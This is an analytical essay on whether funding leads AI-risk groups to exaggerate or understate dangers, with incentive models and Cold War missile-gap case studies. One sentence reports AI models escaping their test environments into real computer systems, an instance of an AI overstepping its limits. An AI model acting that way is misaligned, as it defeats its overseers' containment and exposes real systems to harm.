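# Do Organizations Funded to Study AI Dangers Exaggerate Them?

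## What threat inflation is and why AI risk groups are accused of it

AI risk organizations study whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause disasters, including human extinction, and how to prevent them. Many are funded by grants from donors who already consider the danger serious. Critics suspect that groups whose income depends on a danger will exaggerate it. Defenders reply that the groups warn because they have good reason to, and that the AI industry, which has the most money at stake, mostly benefits from playing the danger down.

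### The quarrel of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors and the nonprofits they pay had manufactured Americans' distrust of the technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the charge to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI rules or moratoriums. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a few donors in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied much of the early money for AI risk research. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

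As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. This is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. His reply is now somewhat out of date, since by September 2026 a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Donors may have helped to spread that fear. So may the news that summer that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and into real computer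 systems, and the poll doesn't show how much either contributed.

The dispute intensified sharply on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Within days, the chief executives of both companies called for slower development.

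Trump answered on 14 September that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against the technology, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Sacks renewed his attack on groups linked to the movement. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Fox News carried the same accusation against Moskovitz's network in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). AI companies were also targeted. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic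 CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an effort to make Anthropic's Dario Amodei the face of "doomerism".

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the most specific version of the charge, made by a researcher named Parker Thayer. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who expect an AI catastrophe had amplified Coxon's posts in the first minutes, and that these people and the AI firms belonged to overlapping funding networks. Thayer concluded that this was the start of a "well-funded PR operation" for regulation. The pattern is consistent with coordination, but also with like-minded people following one another online and sharing what they agree with.

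Coxon's finances are evidence against the simplest motive for exaggeration, which is money. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and told reporters that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares rules out hype meant to raise their value, but not hype meant to win approval from friends, which is closer to what AI researcher Ben Goertzel alleges in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel thinks an effective-altruist network orchestrated the publicity, but he grants that Coxon's belief "seems heartfelt" and says Coxon held it before joining either company.

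### What counts as inflation

Political scientists who study war used the term "threat inflation" long before the debate about AI. Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall define it as an attempt by elites to make people worry about a danger more widely or more urgently than "a disinterested analysis would justify". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes this definition in an essay on American foreign policy.

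Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter on US defence politics for the Cato Institute, adds that inflation "need not involve lying". A common method is to describe the worst case and leave out its probability. Friedman imagines someone warning a skier on New Hampshire's beginner slopes about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but they leave the skier far more frightened than the hill warrants. The claim that "AI could kill everyone" also leaves out a probability, and whether it inflates the threat depends on what that probability is.

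Rosenberg (2025) defines threat inflation more narrowly in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, keeping the term for people who knowingly exaggerate. Those who sincerely believe a danger is enormous and appeal to fear so that others will act are instead said to practice "threat emphasis". Rosenberg concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended. The wider meaning is more useful for a question about funding, because money can influence even sincere people by affecting who gets hired, which topics get studied and which findings get a press release. Threat inflation here therefore means creating concern about a danger beyond what a disinterested assessment of the evidence supports, whether or not anyone lies. A disinterested assessment is the judgement a competent analyst would reach with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Calling a threat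 "inflated" in this sense is not an insult, because an organization can inflate a threat even if everyone in it is honest.

A warning can only be called exaggerated in comparison with that baseline. The lower someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe, the more warnings they will count as inflated, and at zero they will count every one. Avalanche warnings can be checked against the number of avalanches, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, and informed guesses range widely. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put humanity's chance of survival at about zero. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, guessed a 15% chance that AI kills us all, and called that optimistic. Adelstein says AI developers think the chance is a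 few percent.

Disinterested experts are also scarce. Friedman observes that information about foreign missiles or distant militants is so expensive to gather that most of what the public hears comes from the government or analysts tied to it. Similarly, AI companies have the newest models and largely decide which outsiders may examine them, while donors worried about AI fund much of the independent expertise. In practice, the baseline has to be approximated piece by piece, for instance by checking a narrow warning against a later test or by asking equally skilled people whose income does not depend on the answer.

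A warning can later look excessive for three different reasons. Suppose, for example, that the evidence available today supports a 2% chance of some accident in the next ten years.

- An analyst says 2%, and nothing happens. The warning was right. Forty-nine decades in fifty would pass quietly even if the figure were exact, so a disaster that fails to arrive proves very little.
- The true chance was 0.1%, but the best data anyone had were faulty and pointed to 2%. An analyst who reported 2% made an honest error, and an analyst with no stake would have made the same one.
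- An analyst with the same data says 10%, or says only that the accident "could happen any day". That is inflation, even if the analyst believes it.

An honest error is thus a claim that turns out to be wrong, while an inflated claim goes beyond the evidence available when it was made. Over many warnings, honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, so a long run of errors in one direction is suspicious. It doesn't prove inflation, because a whole field can share a mistaken theory without anyone being paid to promote it.

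Threat understatement is the opposite fault. It means conveying less danger than a disinterested assessment supports, including by not mentioning a danger at all. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example on the website of their book about superintelligence, in a page called *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and several other concerns, but not that one. The omission suggests understatement, but he also signed a public statement that year ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A person may inflate a threat for one audience and understate it for another, so a single quotation is seldom enough to show which they tend to do. Understatement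 can also do harm. The Cato essay, though critical of alarmism, cites Europe's early response to Hitler as a case where underestimating a threat had grave consequences.

### Who stands accused

"Doomer" is a loose label, and it covers at least five kinds of body that get their money in different ways.

Grant-funded research nonprofits, such as the Center for AI Safety, produce papers and reports and depend on foundations. Open Philanthropy was the center's main funder in 2022. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, test an AI company's models or safety practices. They may take grants too, but they cannot do their main job unless the companies give them access. Campaign groups want a law or a halt to AI development. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Elon Musk was its main funder until 2021, according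 to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, and Vitalik Buterin then gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, spend public money and answer to ministers. Members of companies' own safety teams, such as Hubinger's at Anthropic, receive salaries and often shares from the company whose products they worry about.

These groups are not entirely separate. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research body, published the extinction statement that Altman signed. Still, research nonprofits, evaluators and campaign groups are the organizations at issue here, because they present themselves as independent of the companies and ask the public to trust them for that reason. Government institutes and company teams are useful mainly for comparison.

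Weiss-Blatt and colleagues sort the accused by motive. In "Panic-as-a-Business," nonprofits argue that humanity faces extinction, so all resources should go to preventing it. In "AI Panic Marketing," companies suggest that their product is powerful enough to be worth buying because it is dangerous enough to need taming. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, adds that large developers can use fear to win rules that burden their competitors, and that entrepreneurs can build businesses helping others comply with those rules.

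The critics disagree, though, about whether AI companies would gain or lose from the regulation their leaders call for. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, whereas Ng thinks some of them want it because it would hurt their rivals more. They cannot both be right about the same rule and the same company. Because anyone can construct a financial motive for either supporting or opposing regulation, such a motive is weak evidence by itself. Ng acknowledges that what drives any particular person is "hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about policies.

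### Two explanations and how to choose between them

Weiss-Blatt holds the general form of the inflation hypothesis, that public alarm about AI exceeds the evidence because a few donors pay for it. She describes the network of AI risk groups as an "inflated ecosystem" that those donors built from the top down. Inflation does not require a conspiracy or even bad faith. Ng describes how someone can make a mild remark about danger, receive attention and praise, make a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent with it. Rosenberg notes that an agency set up to fight a particular threat needs that threat to look serious enough to justify its existence. The hypothesis is also compatible with real danger. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that algorithmic systems can pose real threats, but object to the use of terror in describing them.

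Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view, that the warnings are warranted and money mostly suppresses them. They point out that they and others were warning against smarter-than-human AI years before today's companies existed, and they say the companies "routinely downplay" the issue. Their larger complaint is that the debate shouldn't be about motives at all, because whether anyone profits from discussing a danger has no bearing on whether it is real. They are right about that, but the public and most legislators cannot evaluate the technical arguments and must decide whom to believe, and a speaker's incentives are relevant to that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares are also answering a charge against company executives, so they don't address the nonprofits' donors. Adelstein comes closer to doing so when he says that rich people agreeing about a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

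The two explanations predict different things. If grants inflate claims, people who depend on them should report more danger than equally expert people who do not, and their estimates should rise after they receive the money. Tests of their warnings should usually find less danger than they claimed. The groups should also be slow to publish null results, meaning studies that looked for an effect and did not detect it. If grants instead go to people who already had well-founded beliefs about the danger, funded and unfunded experts should roughly agree once they have seen the same evidence, tests should confirm the warnings about as often as the stated odds imply, and the groups should publish null results themselves. Pressure from the companies would have other effects, such as softened wording, delayed reports, and evaluators who say little about the firms that give them access.

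Funded experts might turn out to be more worried than their peers and to have been so before anyone paid them, as Goertzel says of Coxon. This finding would embarrass both sides. It would mean that donors had selected worried people from a more divided profession and given them staff and publicity, without anyone changing their mind for money. The public would then hear more alarm than the profession as a whole feels, even though the experts were all saying what they believe. To correct this, donors would have to fund some people who disagree with them, since making researchers' pay depend less on their conclusions would not help.

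## Theory: when funding pushes toward alarm and when toward silence

### Who finds it worthwhile to speak

Most people will never investigate whether AI is dangerous, so they depend on those who do. The economist Mancur Olson explained why the people who investigate public questions are rarely representative. Suppose a new missile costs each of 100 million taxpayers $10 and pays one contractor $1 billion. Few taxpayers would spend an evening finding out whether the country needs the missile, since they could save at most $10. The contractor could spend millions on studies of enemy missiles and still gain far more than it spent.

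Benjamin Friedman's chapter for the Cato Institute applies this reasoning to threats. People who stand to gain or lose a lot from a policy gather the information, hire the experts and tell everyone else what to fear. Public beliefs about a danger therefore depend on who would benefit from a response and who would pay for it. If a few people benefit greatly and everyone else pays a little, Friedman expects an expensive response and considerable exaggeration. His main example is US defence spending, and he quotes the politician Les Aspin on the lack of organized opposition to it: "On the other side, there is no other side." If a few people pay heavily for a benefit that everyone shares, the danger may get little response. Little is done, too, when nobody has much at stake. If some groups have a lot to gain and others a lot to lose, both argue their case in public and the debate is more balanced.

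The defence case doesn't fully apply to AI. Safety rules would impose costs on a few very rich companies, while everyone would benefit from a smaller chance of disaster. By Friedman's own reasoning, we should therefore expect the public to hear too little about AI risk. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the companies regulation would hurt also produce and control most of the data about their products' effects, which is another reason to expect too little warning.

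However, Olson's logic applies to convictions as well as money. Friedman says that a few people with strong moral or religious convictions can also dominate a policy, and gives the example of Cuban exiles' influence on US policy toward Cuba. Donors who believe that AI could kill everyone care about it far more than most voters do, and some of them are billionaires. That makes AI regulation a fight between two groups with a lot at stake, which roughly describes the quarrel of 2026.

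Some responses to AI risk also cost the industry nothing. A government might fund more safety research, or subsidize its own AI companies because it fears another country's AI. In both cases, as with the missile, a few organizations receive the money and taxpayers hardly notice the cost. Exaggeration should therefore be easier to find in arguments for spending money on AI than in arguments for restricting it.

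Friedman gives three reasons why supposedly independent defence analysts tend to share the outlook of the defence establishment. People who choose to study weapons are more likely to think weapons are necessary. Many analysts rely on defence money, or hope to, and avoid offending those who provide it. Their influence also depends on there being a danger, because experts aren't invited to testify about threats that have gone away. All three reasons could apply to AI risk researchers, though the second could push them toward alarm or silence, depending on whether they fear offending a worried donor or an AI company.

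### The warning threshold

Olson's logic suggests who will speak up, but not how strong the evidence must be before they do. To help answer that, suppose an organization thinks a danger is real with probability *p* and must either warn or stay silent. Its loss is *a* if it stays silent and the danger is real, *b* if it warns and the danger is not real, and zero if it is right.

Silence then costs pa on average, and a warning costs (1 − p)b. Warning is the cheaper choice when pa > (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

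p > b/(a + b).

If a missed threat does society nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a disinterested analyst would warn about any danger with more than a 10% chance of being real.

Suppose a nonprofit cares about missed threats as much as society does, but loses only 0.25 from a false alarm because alarm attracts grants. Its threshold is 0.25/9.25, or about 0.027. An evaluator that would lose 6 from a false alarm, because an AI company would end its access to the company's models, has a threshold of 6/15, or 0.40.

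If the evidence suggests a 5% chance of danger, the nonprofit warns while the analyst and the evaluator say nothing. If it suggests 25%, the analyst warns too, but the evaluator still says nothing. The same rule produces an unnecessary alarm in the first case and a harmful silence in the second, although all three agree about the probability and none of them has lied.

With these numbers, the evaluator's silence does more harm than the nonprofit's alarm. At 5%, the expected harm to society is 0.95 from warning and 0.45 from silence, so the nonprofit's alarm adds 0.50. At 25%, it is 0.75 from warning and 2.25 from silence, so the evaluator's silence adds 1.50. But this result assumes that missing a threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Many opponents of AI regulation would reject that assumption, and some of the quarrel about "doomers" is a disagreement about b, the harm from a false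 alarm. If a false alarm led to rules that delayed valuable medicines for years, b might be as large as a, the harm from a missed threat, and then nobody should warn below 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the organization gains or loses depending on whether its warning proves correct. That is optimistic for AI catastrophe, because it may take decades to find out, and donors and companies will react long before then. Suppose the nonprofit receives a grant for any warning, true or false. If the grant is worth 0.75, the threshold is 0.025, almost the same as before. If the grant is worth more than 1, it outweighs the loss from a false alarm, and the nonprofit gains by warning even when it knows there is no danger.

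The same change makes the evaluator quieter. If it loses the usual 1 for a false alarm, and also loses access worth 5 after any warning, it stays silent until the probability of danger reaches 60%. If the access is worth more than 9, it never warns. Rewards and punishments that ignore accuracy can therefore do much more damage than those that depend on whether the evaluator turns out to be right. Donors can also punish warnings regardless of accuracy, for instance if they own shares in AI companies and dislike warnings that lower the share price.

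A low threshold for issuing warnings needn't mislead listeners if they know about it. Listeners who knew the nonprofit's threshold would conclude from a warning only that the danger had a better than 2.7% chance of being real. But if they mistook the nonprofit for a disinterested analyst, they would conclude that the chance was above 10%. An organization can avoid this by stating its probability, so that listeners can decide for themselves whether a 5% chance is worth worrying about.

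### Selecting the believers

The threshold describes people who respond to rewards. Donors can also raise the level of alarm by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten of 100 experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and the other ninety put it at 2%, so the average is 4.8%. Each publishes one paper a year. If a donor gives the ten worried experts enough staff to publish five papers a year each, the average estimate across all the papers rises to 12%, though nobody has changed their mind. If an AI company did the same for the ninety calmer experts instead, the average would fall to 2.6%.

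Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a case in medicine where this effect was deadly. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first suggested that such drugs might prevent heart attacks, was cautious about them, and the Harvard researchers judged a drug by whether fewer patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies preferred to fund the quicker method. When Winkle noticed signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth continued to receive money, published a great deal and became influential. The quicker method spread even to researchers without industry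 funding. A large trial published in 1989 found that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

Morganroth used the same methods before and after taking industry money, so there is no sign the money changed his opinions. Checking whether AI researchers' estimates of danger rise after their first grant would likewise miss bias that comes from funding people whose estimates were already high.

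Holman and Bruner also simulated communities of twenty researchers who cared only about the truth and updated their beliefs rationally. The researchers used different methods, some of which made a harmful drug look useful. Industry gave extra resources to the researchers whose methods did this. They then ran more trials, and newcomers were more likely to copy them because they were productive. Even small amounts of funding made the group less likely to reach the correct conclusion. If everyone began with equally accurate methods, the funding had no effect, because industry had no reason to pick one researcher over another. AI risk researchers use methods ranging from philosophical argument to laboratory tests, so funders on both sides have plenty to choose from.

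Adding independent money as a remedy can make the problem worse. If a public agency funds the most productive researchers, it will tend to pick the people whom industry made productive. A government fund for AI safety that rewarded long publication records could unintentionally repeat the original donors' choices.

### Filtering the results

A funder can also leave researchers alone and choose which of their results to publicize. Suppose ten teams test whether a chatbot helps beginners with a dangerous laboratory task, and it actually makes no difference. Chance alone will put the beginners with the chatbot slightly ahead in about five tests and slightly behind in the rest. A campaign group can quote accurate numbers from only the first set as evidence of danger, and the chatbot's maker can do the same with the second set as evidence of safety.

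Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated this strategy, which they take from the tobacco industry. In their model, scientists test a new treatment that works slightly better than the old one. Policymakers do no research and initially doubt the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on real results, but only those that favour the old treatment. In many of the simulations, the scientists became convinced that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

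The propagandist did best when the studies were small. A propagandist who can fund 1,000 observations of the new treatment should split them into 1,000 studies of one observation each and publish only those in which the treatment failed. A single study with all 1,000 observations would very probably show the truth, leaving nothing misleading to publish. Policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to a larger share of the scientists. But if they listened to the same number while more scientists joined the field, they were often easier to fool, because the propagandist had more results that were misleading by chance to choose from.

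Long scientific disputes can also help the propagandist. In each round, the scientists on average pull policymakers toward the truth and the propagandist pulls them away from it, so when the propagandist pulls harder, each additional round makes public opinion less accurate. Even an honest journalist can do some harm. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who always presented one result from each side, policymakers took longer to accept the better treatment.

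The model was built around tobacco, but a group that wanted to spread alarm could filter results just as an industry can, even if it had nothing to sell. AI research should give both many results to choose from, since a team can run a small test of a chatbot in an afternoon. Companies have an extra advantage because they can withhold studies that outsiders never knew existed.

Filtering can also mean requiring stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that when Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results that would occur by luck up to 10% of the time if there were no effect. Collaborative studies of possible harm during the 2020 US election used a much stricter test, which corrected for the number of questions asked. One of them found a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. Luck alone would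 produce a result that strong about 1.5% of the time, but after the correction it no longer counted as significant. It would have passed the test that Meta's researchers used for benefits. The strict standard is defensible, and the lenient one may be too, but using the strict one for harms and the lenient one for benefits makes a product look better than it would under a single standard.

### Choosing which dangers to study

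A funder who never suppresses a result can still decide which questions get studied. Suppose AI systems escaping human control and chatbots harming teenagers are equally serious dangers, and each study of either has a 30% chance of finding something alarming. A donor worried about extinction pays for nine studies of the first danger, and someone else pays for one study of the second. On average, this produces 2.7 alarming findings about loss of control and 0.3 about teenagers. A reader who judges by the number of alarming findings will think the first danger is nine times as serious.

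Companies have used the same method to draw attention away from their products. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on how inactivity causes obesity. Such research can be sound and still mislead people about sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction" and think technology companies now practise it. One of their examples is a Facebook study that attributed political polarization more to users than to the company's algorithm. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) also reports that research with ties to industry leans toward particular topics.

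Checking each claim against the evidence won't catch this kind of bias, because each claim may be correct. Finding it requires looking at the whole list of studies and asking what is missing. For AI, this applies both to safety donors who pay mostly for work on extinction and to companies that let outsiders test only some things.

### Why paid advocates can be useful

The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that paying two people to search for opposite conclusions can produce more evidence than paying one person to search for both, much as a trial relies on a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Their argument is a reason to doubt that only neutral investigators should study AI risk. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the argument and its assumptions.

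A decision maker must choose policy A, policy B or no change. For AI, A might be a new restriction and B the removal of an old one. Someone has to look for evidence in favour of each policy. Each search takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. Good evidence is hard to define in a contract, so the decision maker pays according to which policy is chosen. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the decision maker chooses no change, as when neither search succeeds.

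Suppose one investigator is assigned both searches and receives a bonus whenever the policy changes in either direction. If x is 0.6, searching only for evidence in favour of A earns the bonus 60% of the time. Doing both searches takes twice the effort and earns the bonus only 48% of the time, because exactly one search must succeed. The investigator will therefore never do both, however large the bonus. If x is 0.4, a large enough bonus will get the investigator to do both, but the investigator then receives an average of 6K for searches that cost 2K.

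Using two advocates avoids this problem. The decision maker promises each advocate K/[x(1 − x)] if that advocate's policy wins. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability x(1 − x), so the average payment exactly covers the cost of searching. Both advocates search, at a total cost of 2K.

If this is right, a group that looks only for evidence that AI is dangerous may be useful, as long as someone else looks just as hard for evidence that it is safe and the public hears from both. Each group's bias then matters less than the balance between them. Beniers and colleagues add that letting one advocate finish before the other begins can be cheaper, as when a finance ministry looks for savings in budgets that other ministries have already drafted. The decision maker can then base the second advocate's pay on what the first one found, but decisions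 take longer.

Their model assumes that advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence, which poorly describes the AI industry. A company that finds a serious danger while trying to show that its model is safe can often keep the finding to itself. The opposing sides may also have very unequal resources. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, compare trials in which each side investigates for itself with trials in which the state controls the investigation. They find that letting each side investigate achieves any given level of justice at lower cost, but can produce inefficient and unequal results because each side can investigate only as much as it can afford. AI companies can afford far more investigation than most of their critics. The argument is still a good defence of having critics on both sides, but it supports the current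 contest less strongly.

### Why a company may hide a true warning

Like the evaluator that loses access after any warning, an AI company can be hurt by giving a warning, even an accurate one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders, but it also revealed to rivals that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called it "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a theoretical model in which companies have a reason to conceal dangers they know are real.

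In Ding's model, a company finds solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. It may also have made a research advance that a rival could still match. If the company publishes a warning, defenders protect themselves, which makes an accident less likely. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also gives the rival reason to think it may be falling behind. The rival then decides whether to speed up its research. Speeding up raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both companies. The speedup also hurts the first company more if that company has a lead to lose.

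The two companies settle into a pattern in which the rival speeds up after only some warnings. If it sped up after every one, companies with a lead would mostly keep quiet, and the remaining warnings would come largely from companies without a lead, which the rival would have little reason to chase.

In Ding's numerical example, a company gains 4 from issuing a warning. A rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the company then loses 3 if it has an advance to protect or 1 if it doesn't. The effort of preparing a warning is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 12. An advanced company therefore warns only if that effort is below about 2.18, which is 4 minus 61% of 3. The limit for a less advanced company is 3.39. As a result, advanced companies report 18% of the dangers they find and the others report 28%. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact percentages matter less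 than the result that the companies closest to the frontier are the most likely to say nothing.

Rewarding companies for warnings has mixed effects. When Ding raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7, advanced companies report 33% of dangers and the others 50%, but the rival now speeds up every time, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Publicity counts as a reward, so if companies gain customers by describing their products as frightening, even true warnings could make everyone less safe. The model implies that without outside rewards, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident, because a company would issue one only if the protection outweighed the disadvantage of provoking its rival.

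In the example, a private reporting channel alongside public warnings works better. Defenders still learn of the danger, but the rival often doesn't. So companies of both kinds report just under a third of the dangers they find, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

Ding offers no evidence that companies behave like this, and says that one cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The prediction also depends on a close race. If one company were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress might discourage rivals instead, and it would have less reason to hide what it found. Still, the model provides a reason to expect silence other than fear of regulators or bad publicity. A company could also keep a third-party evaluator silent if it controls what the evaluator may publish.

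### What to look for

If these arguments are right, different sources of funding lead to different errors, and one organization can make both. A nonprofit that lives on grants but needs a company's permission to test its models has reason to sound alarmed about AI in general and to stay quiet about that company. Its statements could look balanced on average even though it is biased in both directions, so a test for bias has to consider the subject of each warning as well as its tone.

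| Source of money or access | Expected direction of error | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from donors worried about AI | Inflation | Researchers' estimates of danger rise after their first grant. If donors merely select believers, the estimates were already high. |
| Small donations from the public | Inflation | Appeals describe worst cases without probabilities, and the more frightening appeals raise more money. |
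| Sales of protection against AI threats | Inflation | Sellers warn most about the dangers their own products address. |
| Government budgets | Inflation of dangers that fit an agency's mission | Warnings continue at the same volume after the danger shrinks. |
| Access that an AI company can withdraw | Understatement | Evaluators publish later and softer reports on companies that give them access than on those that don't. |
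| Salary or shares from an AI company | Understatement, unless publicity or rules on rivals would pay | Staff criticize the company more after they leave and sell their shares. |
| A narrow lead over a rival company | Understatement | The company tells defenders privately about dangers that it doesn't announce. |
| Grants and company access together | Inflation about AI in general, understatement about the company | The same group uses stronger language about the industry than about the company whose models it tests. |

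## Case studies from defence: exaggerated and missed threats

Governments have warned about foreign weapons for so long that historians can now compare many of the warnings with what the other side had. They can rarely do this for AI, so the defence record is a good test of whether estimates of danger follow the interests of the people who make them.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Twice in the 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in weapons that could carry a nuclear bomb to the United States. The first scare concerned bombers. Advocates of air power had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), and a Soviet air show in 1955 seemed to prove them right. The Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers past in different formations, making them look like at least twenty. Because some aircraft are always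 out of service, twenty in the air suggested a fleet of perhaps forty. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes how American analysts then overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957.

The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers of its own, estimated that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. In the summer of 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House then refused the Air Force's request for extra B-52s, according to a CIA account in C&E Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. When the CIA began lowering its figures that November, some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get money, or that the White House had reduced the new ones to save it. The flights were secret, so nobody who knew about the photographs could tell them the real reason.

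The missile scare began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies issued joint estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviets would soon have, and any agency that disagreed could add a dissent. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records how the joint figures changed. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* gives the armed services' separate figures for 1960.

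| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | 500 missiles at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 launchers at that time |
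| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

Even the figure of 10–25 turned out to be somewhat high. By 1961 the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

The alarm helped the Air Force argue for a larger share of the defence budget and gave opposition politicians such as John F. Kennedy a way to attack President Eisenhower. It also let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threaten the West with missiles he didn't have.

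In 1960 the Air Force expected four times as many Soviet missiles as the Army and Navy did, although all the agencies had the same evidence. Their interests could explain the difference, since a Soviet missile force was a reason to give the Air Force money, possibly at the other services' expense. Bird and Bird say the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to benefit, but add that the services' estimates reflected their convictions.

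But self-interest doesn't explain the whole error. The CIA had no missiles or bombers to buy, and its estimate was still far too high. Even the Army and Navy, which had a reason to guess low, expected at least twice as many launchers as the Soviets had. Much of the error was probably honest. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in an unpublished note of February 1961 that the evidence on numbers was so poor that he would rather have given none, but that the weapon was too important to say nothing. The analysts had also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missile bases did not mean there were none.

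Better evidence settled the question. In August 1960, the first fully successful flight of the Corona spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel secretly working for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. As satellites covered more of the country, many suspected missile bases turned out to be something else or barely under construction. By September the joint estimate had fallen to about a tenth of its 1960 level. The Air Force lowered its own estimate too, but only to 50. One of its reasons, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961), was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force.

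### Team B

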